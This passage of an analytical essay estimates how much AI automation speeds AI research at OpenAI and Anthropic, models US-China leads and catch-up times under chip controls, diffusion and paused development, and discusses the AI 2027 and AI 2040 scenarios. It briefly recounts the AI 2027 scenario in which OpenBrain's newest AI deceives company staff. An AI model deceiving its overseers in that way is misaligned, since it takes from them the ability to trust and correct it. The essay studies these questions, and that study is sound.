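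The factor of seven is so large partly because the loss had been falling so slowly before, and it does not mean that OpenAI is progressing seven times as fast. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in those years, mostly through training that taught them to reason, which does not lower the loss. The measurement is also in doubt because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison, and had little test data that the models had not seen in training.

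Pachocki says OpenAI attributes the faster fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to its most recent models. Loss falls both when a company uses more compute and when it finds better algorithms, so the two effects cannot be separated using the curve alone.

### The multiplier these figures support

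METR's findings at Anthropic allow a rough estimate of the progress multiplier. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. The multiplier calculation sets the old pace of progress at 1 and assumes that compute and algorithms each contributed half. If the pace is now 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. Compute contributes 0.5 in both cases, so algorithms contribute 1.5 with AI and 0.7 without it. The multiplier is 1.5/0.7, or about 2.1.

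| Total speed-up | Pace without AI | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

If AI caused only half of the increase to 2, the multiplier would be 1.5. For OpenAI, the same method gives about 1.3 even if AI caused the whole rise from 14 to 16.4 points a year. That is close to the 1.2 implied by its staff's answers. The evidence for autumn 2026 best supports a multiplier somewhat above 1 at OpenAI and about 2 at Anthropic. None of it supports the multiplier of 5 that *AI 2027* gives for a superhuman coder.

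The estimate for Anthropic is the more doubtful of the two, because the public can't see the evidence for attributing its faster progress to AI. Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much". METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models.

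New methods alone could produce a similar acceleration, so a doubling of the pace is not in itself a sign that AI is doing research. The leading models' pace on the ECI had already more than doubled when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months developers also used more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more compute on each answer. AI can't have caused much of that jump, since technical staff put its value at only 1.3 even in March 2025. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

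More compute is another possible cause, even at Anthropic. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but a company may also have had more compute for experiments. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since January 2025, when the company began counting. OpenAI linked the rise to the spread of coding agents, but noted that its compute had also grown significantly.

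The choice of tests may also exaggerate the acceleration. Anthropic's index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which are the tasks companies can most easily train on. Epoch looked for the earlier acceleration in WeirdML, where a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, and found none. METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

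### Records that would settle the question

Companies already have much of the information needed to separate these causes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research. The table lists the ones most directly relevant to the progress multiplier.

| Company record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
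| How compute is divided between uses | Whether researchers had more chips for experiments, and how many chips the agents took |
| Number of researchers | Whether a larger staff explains faster progress |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work still depends on people |
| Trials that compare people with and without AI | The task speed-up, without relying on opinion |
| Share of research spending that goes on machines | Whether AI is replacing labour or adding to it |

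Suppose, for example, that a company's algorithms are improving twice as fast as before, and the first two records show that it has twice as much compute for experiments, and 20% more researchers, than it would have needed to keep up the old pace. Under the formula L^0.6 × C^0.4, those resources would have sped up progress by 1.2^0.6 × 2^0.4, or about 1.5, with no AI at all. That leaves a multiplier of less than 1.4 that AI could explain. If compute and staff had kept to their old trends, the whole factor of 2 would need another explanation, and AI would be a stronger candidate.

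The calculation also needs a measure of how fast algorithms are improving, such as the compute needed each quarter to reach a fixed level of ability. METR saw data of this kind at Anthropic. Even all these records together would not show whether AI helped people find a new method. Companies could test for AI's effect by giving randomly chosen research teams the newest agents months before others and comparing what the teams achieved.

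Chan and colleagues consider staff numbers, the division of compute and the share of spending relatively straightforward for companies to track. Records of researchers' time take more effort, and controlled trials take much more. Companies could use Epoch AI's list of more than sixty tasks that make up AI research as a common format for time records. OpenAI has already used the list to classify what its agents do.

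Commercial secrecy is the main obstacle to publishing these measurements. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive figures, including how they divide their compute, to governments in confidence, and that governments could then publish industry-wide totals. The totals would show whether AI research as a whole was speeding up, but not which company was speeding up most, which an estimate of a lead requires.

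## From multipliers to months in the AI 2027 race

The evidence from 2026 supports progress multipliers of roughly 1 to 2, which are too small to change a lead quickly. In *AI 2027*, the multipliers become large and differ between OpenBrain and its fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the gap between the two companies in months at several dates.

### The leads in the scenario

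In early 2026, OpenBrain's AI gives it a multiplier of 1.5. By January 2027 the latest version of that AI gives 2, and its successor gives 3. The multiplier is 4 in March, when OpenBrain has its superhuman coder (the supplement's estimate was 5), and 10 in June, when the company makes almost a year of algorithmic progress every month.

In AI 2027, DeepCent is six months behind in mid-2026, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. AI Futures Project explains the lag in a note, which says that DeepSeek released R1 only a month after OpenAI's o1, but OpenAI had probably worked on o1 for many months and so had something about as good as R1 well before o1's release. The forecast did well, as the Chinese lag on Epoch's index averaged six months from January to September 2026.

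Two events then help DeepCent. The Chinese government pools the country's AI research under DeepCent's leadership, and in February 2027 China steals the weights (the trained parameters) of OpenBrain's best model. In September 2027 OpenBrain finds signs that its newest AI is deceiving the company's staff. The scenario splits into two endings in October, when a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using that AI.

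| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | Stated lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.5 | Not given | Six months |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | Two months |
| September 2027 | 50 | Not given | Two months |
| October 2027 | 70 | Not given | Two months |
| November 2027, race ending | About 250 | Not given | Three months |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | Not given | Not given | None |
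| February 2028, slowdown ending | 200 | 150 | A small lead, not in months |

In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on, and DeepCent falls from two months behind to three. After that, AI 2027 gives no lead in months. DeepCent's AI is "mildly superhuman" in early 2028, when OpenBrain already has a superintelligence. The race ends in 2029, when the US and China replace both systems with one that the two AIs design together.

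In the slowdown ending of Kokotajlo and colleagues' AI 2027, OpenBrain shuts down the AI that gave it a multiplier of 70 and switches to a safer one that gives 20. In November the US government makes OpenBrain's American rivals sell it most of their chips, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. OpenBrain still loses its lead because of the switch, and in December the two programmes are level. By February 2028 the extra chips have put OpenBrain slightly ahead again. American cyberattacks are also slowing China's progress by 40%, so if DeepCent's multiplier of 150 does not already allow for them, OpenBrain's 200 should be compared with 90.

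In AI 2027, OpenBrain's lead over China shrinks from six months to two between mid-2026 and August 2027, while OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 1.5 to 25. A lead can shrink in months while the follower falls further behind in ability, as a simpler example shows, so the shorter lead doesn't necessarily mean that China is catching up.

### Six months at unequal speeds

Suppose a leader and a follower both progress at human pace, the pace they would manage without AI, and the follower is six months behind. On 1 January the leader's multiplier jumps to 10 and the follower's to 2, and both keep those speeds for six months. If we count progress in months of human-pace research, with zero at the leader's position on 1 January, the follower starts at −6.

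By 1 July the leader has done 6 × 10 = 60 months of human-pace research. The follower has done 6 × 2 = 12 months, which takes it from 6 months behind the leader's starting point to 6 months past it. The gap has grown ninefold, from 6 months to 54.

The leader passed 6 after 0.6 months, around 19 January. The follower's calendar lag on 1 July is therefore 5.4 months, slightly shorter than at the start. But at its current speed, the follower needs 54 ÷ 2 = 27 months to reach the leader's current position.

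| Date | Leader's position | Follower's position | Gap in research | Calendar lag | Forward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 0 | −6 | 6 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 1 April | 30 | 0 | 30 months | 3 months | 15 months |
| 1 July | 60 | 6 | 54 months | 5.4 months | 27 months |

The forward-looking gap on 1 January is three months because the follower has just doubled its speed. By 1 April the calendar lag has halved, although the gap in research is five times as large. Until then the follower, moving at 2, was covering ground that the leader had covered at 1. After 1 April it covers ground that the leader covered at 10, and the lag grows again. The general rule is

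change in calendar lag per month = 1 − f/l

where f is the follower's pace now and l is the pace the leader had when it stood where the follower stands now. Up to April the change is 1 − 2/1, a fall of one month per month. After April it is 1 − 2/10, a rise of 0.8. Since f is never negative, the lag can never grow by more than a month per month, however fast the leader goes. An analyst who watches only the calendar lag will notice an acceleration late.

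In AI 2027, DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. OpenBrain's multiplier is then 1.5, so the lag equals nine months of human-pace research. In August 2027 the lag is two months, but OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 to 25 during those months. If it rose smoothly, it averaged about 16, and OpenBrain did about 33 months of human-pace research in that time. DeepCent's lag has therefore fallen by two-thirds in calendar time but almost quadrupled in research.

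### Adding chips and diminishing returns

The example so far covers only algorithms. If computing power supplies half of progress and keeps growing at its usual rate, a multiplier of 10 makes total progress 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 times as fast, which AI 2027 gives as about 5. The follower's multiplier of 2 makes its progress 1.5 times as fast. After six months the gap is 6 + 6 × (5.5 − 1.5) = 30 months of ordinary progress instead of 54. The calendar lag is 5.5 months and the forward-looking gap is 20 months.

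Improvements also get harder to find. AI Futures Project illustrates this with the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4. If that cost normally halves every year, a multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days, but progress might level off after only five to ten halvings.

For a milder form of diminishing returns, suppose that algorithmic progress depends on how many times the total stock of research has doubled, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed for one of their later milestones. Let S be a programme's stock in months of human-pace research, and let the leader start with 120, or ten years' worth. Then

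algorithmic progress since 1 January = 120 × ln(S/120)

The factor of 120 makes the first month of research count as almost one month of progress. The leader's stock grows from 120 to 180, which gives 49 months of progress instead of 60. The follower's grows from 114 to 126, which still gives 12 months. With algorithms supplying half of all progress, the gap is about 24 months.

| What the example includes | Gap after six months | Calendar lag | Forward-looking gap |
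|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms only | 54 months | 5.4 months | 27 months |
| Chips supply half of progress | 30 months | 5.5 months | 20 months |
| Chips and diminishing returns | 24 months | 5.5 months | 18 months |

The corrections more than halve the capability gap, but they reduce the forward-looking gap by only a third and barely change the calendar lag. Diminishing returns do little to shorten the lag because the follower faces them too. A hard limit would help the follower more. If algorithms could improve only as far as five more years of human research would take them, the leader in the first version of the example would reach the limit on 1 July and the follower would catch up 27 months later.

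The effect is modest with 2026 multipliers. Suppose the leader has a multiplier of 2, about the estimate for Anthropic, and a follower six months behind has 1.2. The leader's total progress then runs at 1.5 and the follower's at 1.1. After a year, the calendar lag is 7.2 months and the forward-looking gap is almost ten months.

### What moves the follower's multiplier

The 27-month figure depends on the follower's multiplier staying at 2 even after 1 April, when the follower reaches the ability that gave the leader a multiplier of 10. If ability alone determined the multiplier, the follower's would also rise to 10 on 1 April. On 1 July the follower would be 30 months of research behind, but only three months behind by either clock. It would stay three months behind for as long as both programmes continued the same way, because a follower with the leader's resources repeats the leader's path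 after a fixed delay.

The scenario is closer to this version. DeepCent's multiplier in August 2027 is 10, the same as OpenBrain's two months earlier. DeepCent then falls further behind because it has only 10% of the world's AI computing power, against OpenBrain's 20%. Under the formula L^0.6 × C^0.4, having half the chips for experiments would leave DeepCent moving at 76% of the pace OpenBrain had at the same level. If it could also run only half as many AI researchers, it would move at 50%. The calendar lag would then grow by a quarter to half a month each month, from two months in August to between 2.7 and 3.5 in November. AI 2027 gives a lag of three months in November, so its multipliers and stated leads are consistent.

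Stealing the leader's weights immediately raises the follower's multiplier, because its researchers can then use the leader's best AI. AI Futures Project estimated that China could have sped up its research by nearly 50% by stealing OpenBrain's model of early 2026. The model China steals in February 2027 triples OpenBrain's own pace. In the worked example, suppose the follower obtains the leader's newest model on 1 April and can build on it as well as the leader could, but has half the chips and so has a multiplier of 5 instead of 10. By 1 July the follower is at 45 and the leader at 60. The theft cuts the calendar lag from 5.4 months to 1.5, and the forward-looking gap from 27 months to three.

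That is a large effect for one event, and a comparison within the scenario also suggests a large effect. In July 2027 OpenBrain's American rivals release AIs nearly as capable as those OpenBrain had in January, so they are about six months behind. In August DeepCent, with stolen weights and pooled chips, is two months behind.

The benefit of the theft fades, though, because the stolen model gets better only if the thief can improve it. OpenBrain tightens its security after the theft, and by August DeepCent has to train its own models. Stealing the weights also does not give DeepCent more chips, although the stolen AI helps its engineers get more out of their mix of older and weaker chips.

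A follower can also gain from models that the leader sells openly. Its researchers can use them to write code and plan experiments, which gives the follower roughly the multiplier the leader had when it first used those models, reduced by any shortage of chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese companies of using American models in this way, and lists continued access to them as one reason China might stay close. The leader can limit this benefit by keeping its best models to itself. OpenBrain withholds its two strongest models of early 2027 and releases only a smaller version of the second, in July.

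### Why five times the chips meant only a few months

Critics of *AI 2027* thought it underestimated China. AI Futures Project replied in *Why America Wins* that China would stay three to six months behind through 2028, mainly because it had too few chips. *AI 2027* itself has DeepCent only two months behind for part of 2027. In 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on chips as American ones and, by the group's estimate, paying 60% more for the same computing power. They were therefore buying less than a sixth as much computing power, so the group saw no sign that the fivefold gap would close by 2027.

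A six-month lead is compatible with a fivefold advantage because a race between programmes depends on the chips each one controls, and American chips are divided among several companies. Google, which probably had the most chips, had about 15% of the world's total and used some of them for other things. OpenAI had 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China put 10% of the world's chips into one national project while the leading American company had 15% to 20%, the American company would have 1.5 to 2 times as many chips as the Chinese project.

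AI Futures Project does not show how it converted this advantage into months. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, equates ten times the computing power with a lead of one to two years, as a rule of thumb. If each further tenfold increase adds the same lead, the lead in months is 12 to 24 times the base-10 logarithm of the advantage.

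| Advantage in computing power | Lead under the rule |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2 to 4 months |
| 2 times | 4 to 7 months |
| 5 times | 8 to 17 months |
| 10 times | 12 to 24 months |

This rough rule reconciles the two estimates. If each country ran a single programme, five times the chips would be worth about a year. One American company would have an advantage of 1.5 to 2 times over a united Chinese project, which is worth two to seven months, close to the forecast of three to six. Most of the difference between a short lead and a long one comes from the assumption that China pools its chips and America does not. When the American government pools American chips in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's advantage goes back up to five times.

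The group also had to explain why better methods would not make up for China's shortage of chips. One reason is that methods leak in both directions, so neither country can keep a large advantage in algorithms for long. Another is that the United States recruits from the whole world.

Its last reason is that chips limit what extra talent can achieve. The multiplier of 25 for a superhuman researcher already assumes a talent pool about a thousand times as large as today's. The group writes that on that scale, a Chinese talent pool two to four times as large "barely even registers".

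This argument is weaker than the others. If a thousandfold increase in researchers speeds progress up 25 times, and every doubling helps equally, each doubling speeds it up 1.38 times. Twice the talent would then make algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast, and four times the talent 1.9 times as fast. That could cancel an advantage of 1.5 to 2 times in chips for experiments. A stronger reason to forecast an American lead is doubt that China has such an advantage in talent, which the group granted only for the sake of argument.

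### How chip controls could change the lead

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines the same question for companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power. In 2025, for example, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) together. A company with so much less compute can try to invent better methods than the leaders, copy theirs, or train on their models' outputs.

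Epoch doubts that companies with few chips can out-invent the leaders, who can run more experiments and pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Copying the leaders is faster. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, and several companies followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. But a copier still needs perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader keeps improving, and the leaders copy too.

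Training on the leaders' outputs narrows the gap most, because it mainly benefits the follower. Epoch guesses, on evidence it calls patchy, that it reduces a tenfold disadvantage by "several times". If the factor were three, the remaining disadvantage would be 3.3 times, or six to 13 months under Alexander's rule. Epoch measured China's average lag since 2023 at seven months, which is inside that range.

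Epoch adds that AI-assisted research could widen the capability gap even if the chip gap stays the same. The same chips run both the experiments and the AI researchers who design them, so a company with more chips has an advantage in both. Anthropic makes a stronger claim, that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead. In its first scenario for 2028, the United States tightens chip controls and stops Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead, and China does not match them until 2029 or 2030. In its second scenario, the United States does neither, and China is only a few months behind.

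Anthropic cites a study which found that stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Under Alexander's rule, that gives a lead of 12 to 25 months, almost exactly Anthropic's range. However, that ratio compares whole countries. If China pooled its chips while five or six American companies divided theirs, the leading American programme would have a much smaller advantage, and its lead would be shorter than Anthropic expects unless compounding made up the difference. Anthropic's first scenario is closer to the best case for America than to a central forecast.

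America's advantage depends heavily on how its government writes and enforces chip export rules. Astral Codex Ten reports projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much if smuggling continued as before, and about twice as much if the government let Nvidia sell its advanced chips to China. These are one year's additions, so they would change the totals only over several years. AI Futures Project thought that weak enforcement would leave America with a slight lead in 2027, which would shrink to almost nothing by 2030, when China could make more of its own chips. It thought that strict enforcement could preserve a strong American lead until 2035 or later.

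As well as smuggling chips, Chinese companies could get around the controls by using chips remotely. In May 2026 Anthropic pointed out that American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, and cited a report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate had not. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

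The rule's effect depends on how much of their computing power Chinese companies rent abroad and how many licences the government grants. Under Alexander's rule, a programme that lost half its chips would eventually fall another four to seven months behind. The loss would take time to appear in the calendar lag, because Chinese companies can still release models they trained abroad before November.

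## How long a leader that stops stays ahead

Chip controls slow a follower, but a leader can also choose to slow down so that safety research can catch up with its models. In an earlier ChinaTalk interview, Amodei suggested that a country two years ahead might use six months of its lead to make its AI safe. A leader that stops stays ahead only until the follower catches up. Gan's model calculates how much longer this catch-up time is than the calendar lag when the follower has been learning from the leader.

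### The catch-up formula

In Gan's simplest version, the follower's speed has two parts. Its own research adds a fixed amount of ability, a, each month. Diffusion adds δG, where G is the capability gap and δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader.

Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks at the follower's full speed, a + δG. Own research closes the same amount every month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever is left. Solving for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives

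catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG/a

Here G is the gap on the day the leader stops, and u compares the two sources of progress on that day. If the follower had been keeping pace with the leader until then, it was gaining a + δG a month, so its calendar lag was G/(a + δG). Dividing the first quantity by the second leaves an expression in u alone:

catch-up time / calendar lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

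Without diffusion the ratio is 1, and a six-month lag buys a six-month stop. The ratio rises without limit as diffusion grows.

Gan applies this to a calendar lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months. The ratio is 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies 3.9/4.9, or 80%, of the follower's progress, and its own research supplies the other 20%. The table shows the gap after the leader stops, with ability measured in months of the leader's earlier progress.

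| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left | Follower's speed | Share of speed from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and takes another six months to close the rest, because by then it has little left to copy.

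### Where the 12 months come from

Gan assumes that China would need 12 months to catch up and calculates the 80% from that, so the formula is not evidence for the 12 months. Both the lag and the catch-up time come from *How to pace the US frontier*, which AI Futures Project published on 5 August 2026 after spending "the better part of a week" on its proposals. The group published no calculation behind the 12 months. Gan set the lag at six months, the middle of the group's four-to-eight-month range, and calls both figures scenario inputs, not estimates. For the same 12-month catch-up time, diffusion would have to supply 94% of the follower's progress if the lag were four months and 58% if it were eight.

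To predict a catch-up time, an analyst would have to reverse the calculation and start from a measured diffusion share, s. The ratio then simplifies to −ln(1 − s)/s, which gives these results for a six-month lag.

| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6 months |
| 25% | 6.9 months |
| 50% | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 12 months |
| 90% | 15 months |

Nobody has measured what share of followers' progress comes from the leader's work. Diffusion seems to happen on a large scale. The Decoder reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But the number of exchanges doesn't show how much of the three companies' progress came from them.

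Data on many developers show that laggards catch up. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) used Arena's ratings and found that developers improve more in the categories where they trail their competitors. The top of the rankings has also become more crowded. Gan's diffusion term would produce this pattern, but so would developers working harder on their weak categories. Ratings are also noisy, so a developer whose score was low by chance will tend to score higher next time, even without learning from others.

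The closest a leader has come to stopping was in 2025, when the best American score on Epoch's index barely rose for seven months after OpenAI released o3. Eight months after that release, no Chinese model had overtaken o3. That is somewhat longer than the average Chinese lag, as the formula predicts. But this is only one case, and a shortage of chips could explain the delay just as well as fading diffusion could.

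Estimates of computing power suggest a shorter catch-up time. In Gan's full version, research speeds up as AI improves and as companies add chips. When this version is fitted to the six and 12 months, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace at the same level of ability. The leader would manage that pace with 1.7% of its chips, because research speed in Gan's model grows with the square root of compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for Forethought, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. At equal ability, the Chinese laboratory's own research might then run at 53% of the American pace. Gan's calculations give a catch-up time of 7.6 months for a follower at 42% and six months for one at 71%, so Parrack's figure implies about seven months.

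Catching up could still take a year if Chinese researchers get much less out of each chip than Americans do, but the difference would have to be enormous to bring 53% down to 13%. The known difference in compute fits a catch-up time of seven to nine months better than it fits 12 months.

Theft would make the lead shorter than any of these estimates. In the model, diffusion closes the gap gradually (by 10.6% a month in the full version), but a follower that stole the leader's newest weights would close most of it in a day. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" while such theft remains possible.

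### Why the margin shrinks during a joint pause

If both countries stop improving their models, the capability gap stays the same, but the catch-up time shortens because both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so under the square-root rule a programme's research capacity doubles every year.

If the follower secretly restarts after a year, its own research runs twice as fast as it would have at the start of the pause. That lowers u from 3.9 to about 2, and the simple formula gives a catch-up time of 8.2 months instead of 12. For a restart after two years, it gives 5.1 months. Gan's full version gives 8.6 months for a restart after one year and 5.7 after two. Catch-up time falls by less than half when the follower's own research doubles in speed, because diffusion does not speed up in the same way.

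The shrinking margin makes a fixed inspection standard dangerous. An agreement might require inspectors to discover a secret programme within a year, which would be just soon enough if the follower restarted on the first day. If the follower restarted after 12 months and inspectors found out ten months later, they would have met the standard, but the follower would already have been ahead for more than a month.

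A follower six months behind the leader, with as many chips, would catch up 4.4 months after the start of the pause, even without diffusion. It would take less than six months because it would repeat the leader's last six months of work with more chips than the leader used. A follower with half the leader's chips would take exactly six months, because the leader had that many chips six months ago.

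Gan also works out how long two governments would choose to keep such an agreement, given that inspections cost money. In the main example each government receives 2.5 units of value if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A government that breaks out secretly receives 3.2 if it escapes discovery in time and 1.0 if it does not, because the other side then restarts. Let m be the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make about a secret programme, and w the number of months before the programme catches up. The chance of escaping discovery is e^(−mw), so cheating does not pay if

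e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

This requires m × w to be at least 0.38. Monitoring costs each government 27m units, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 units it gains by pausing instead of racing, so m cannot exceed 0.056. The follower's catch-up time must therefore be at least 6.9 months, and it falls below that after about 19 months of pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the governments would never sign.

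These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose, and no evidence supports any particular values. When Gan instead took the risks from a scenario in which full-speed development has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, the agreement lasted about three days at the same monitoring cost. The downward trend in the catch-up time is much firmer, because it depends only on the stock of chips growing and the follower doing some research of its own.

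### What lengthens the catch-up time

Gan tested three ways of holding the follower back, each applied to the 12-month case.

| Change | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.3 months |
| Cut the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter | 13.5 months |
| Halve diffusion | 14.9 months |

Tighter security and measures against distillation would reduce diffusion, while chip controls would reduce the follower's own research. A 10% cut in diffusion and a 10% cut in the follower's own research each add about 0.6 months to the time the leader stays ahead, so small cuts to either are about equally useful. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months and halving the growth of research capacity adds only 1.3, but that doesn't make security twice as valuable as chip controls, because halving the growth rate leaves the follower's present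 speed unchanged and takes effect slowly. Amodei's proposals include restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment as well as protection against theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express.

Less diffusion also shortens the catch-up time for a given lead. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for assumes an end to distillation, so doubling it would overstate the catch-up time. The doubling in Gan's example depends on the follower getting 80% of its progress from the leader. If stopping distillation cut that share to 25%, a 12-month lag would give a catch-up time of just under 14 months, only slightly longer than a six-month lag gives with heavy diffusion.

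### Slowing down alone

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent the time making AI safe. Without an agreement, the United States could stop for only one year, even on the generous estimate. According to *US-China AI rivalry puts global AI governance at a crossroads* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei recognises this limit. President Trump opposed any slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

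Amodei proposes slowing down, though, and a leader that slows can stay ahead longer than one that stops. In the simple version of Gan's model, the follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in the worked example runs at a fifth of the leader's old pace. If the leader drops to half speed, the gap shrinks from six months of progress to 2.2 and stays there. The leader could then stop completely for less than seven months before the follower catches up, down more than 40% from the original 12.

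The minimum research the leader must do to stay ahead depends on how fast the follower's own research is, which is disputed. In Gan's full version, the leader keeps its lead if it uses just 0.86% of its compute to improve its models, compared with 50% at full speed. If the follower had 1/3.5 of the leader's compute, as Parrack estimates, the leader would need to use about 14%. Parrack still considers slowing down practical, because the rest of the compute could go to safety, security and running AI for customers and the armed forces.

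Other American companies also have to slow down. In Gan's (2026) companion model of three racing laboratories, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the others slow only partly when one holds back. A foreign follower would also keep learning from whichever company was still moving. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, but it covers safety controls and audits and sets no limit on speed.

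Forecasters disagree about when a leader should use up its lead. AI Futures Project wants the delay to come late, when AI is most dangerous but also most useful for safety research, and so prefers a cap on each company's estimated monthly risk. Gan finds that if a follower keeps racing, such a cap lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65% but raises the worldwide chance from 80% to 97%, because the follower, with weaker safety research, catches up just as the technology becomes most dangerous. Spreading the delay over the whole period, by spending 5% of compute on research and 25% on safety throughout, lowers the worldwide chance to 41%. These percentages depend on the 75% figure, which AI Futures Project gave as an example while admitting great uncertainty. The reason the cap raises the worldwide risk does not depend on that figure, and it is a serious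 objection to delaying late without an agreement.

### AI 2040: Plan A

An agreement with China would remove the one-year limit. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a forecast, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI development when AI matches the top human experts in 2035, and resume in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in the scenario. Both countries declare their chips, inspectors audit data centres, and companies may train models only in audited clusters. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan, note that the pause can continue indefinitely if researchers have not worked out how to keep AI under control.

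Gan estimates that a 12-month pause lowers the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29% if the leader stops alone and to 27% if both countries stop. An agreement therefore adds little in the first year, but it is valuable after that, because a 24-month joint pause lowers the chance to 7%. These results assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes developing AI that surpasses human experts. If the danger lasts until the second country finishes too, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month joint pause is still 79%.

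For a leader that starts 12 months ahead and pauses for five years while compute doubles every six months, the simple formula gives a catch-up time of less than one month at the end of the pause. Plan A limits compute growth to one doubling a year, partly by making countries trade permits for compute. At that rate, the catch-up time after five years would be about four months, much longer than one month but well short of the 6.9 months in Gan's example.

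One participant in the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement preferred a variant that restricts the supply of compute much more heavily and lets work on algorithms continue. In Gan's model this would make the margin last longer, because the stock of chips shortens it. But better algorithms also shorten the catch-up time, and inspectors can't count them as they can count chips.

The group's answer to the build-up of chips is what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal collapsed, the two sides would destroy the computing power they had added since signing it. In Gan's game, by contrast, a government that discovers cheating can only restart its own programme. Destroying chips would not help inspectors discover a secret programme sooner, but it would leave the cheat with much less to gain.

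Plan A also requires companies to publish their research, so the two countries would probably have similar abilities by 2035. The catch-up time would then be zero from the start, because any secret progress would put the cheating country ahead. In that case, Gan instead uses the time a cheating country would need to build a decisive lead. If six months of full-speed progress were enough, the two governments in Gan's example would never agree to pause. If it took 12 months, they would keep the agreement for about a year, and if it took 18, for almost two years.

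## The argument that a few months' lead could be militarily decisive

Gan's results for a joint pause depend on how many months of secret progress a cheat would need to build a decisive lead, which nobody knows. Some writers on AI think a few months could be enough once AI begins to improve itself, and much of the case for racing China depends on their being right.

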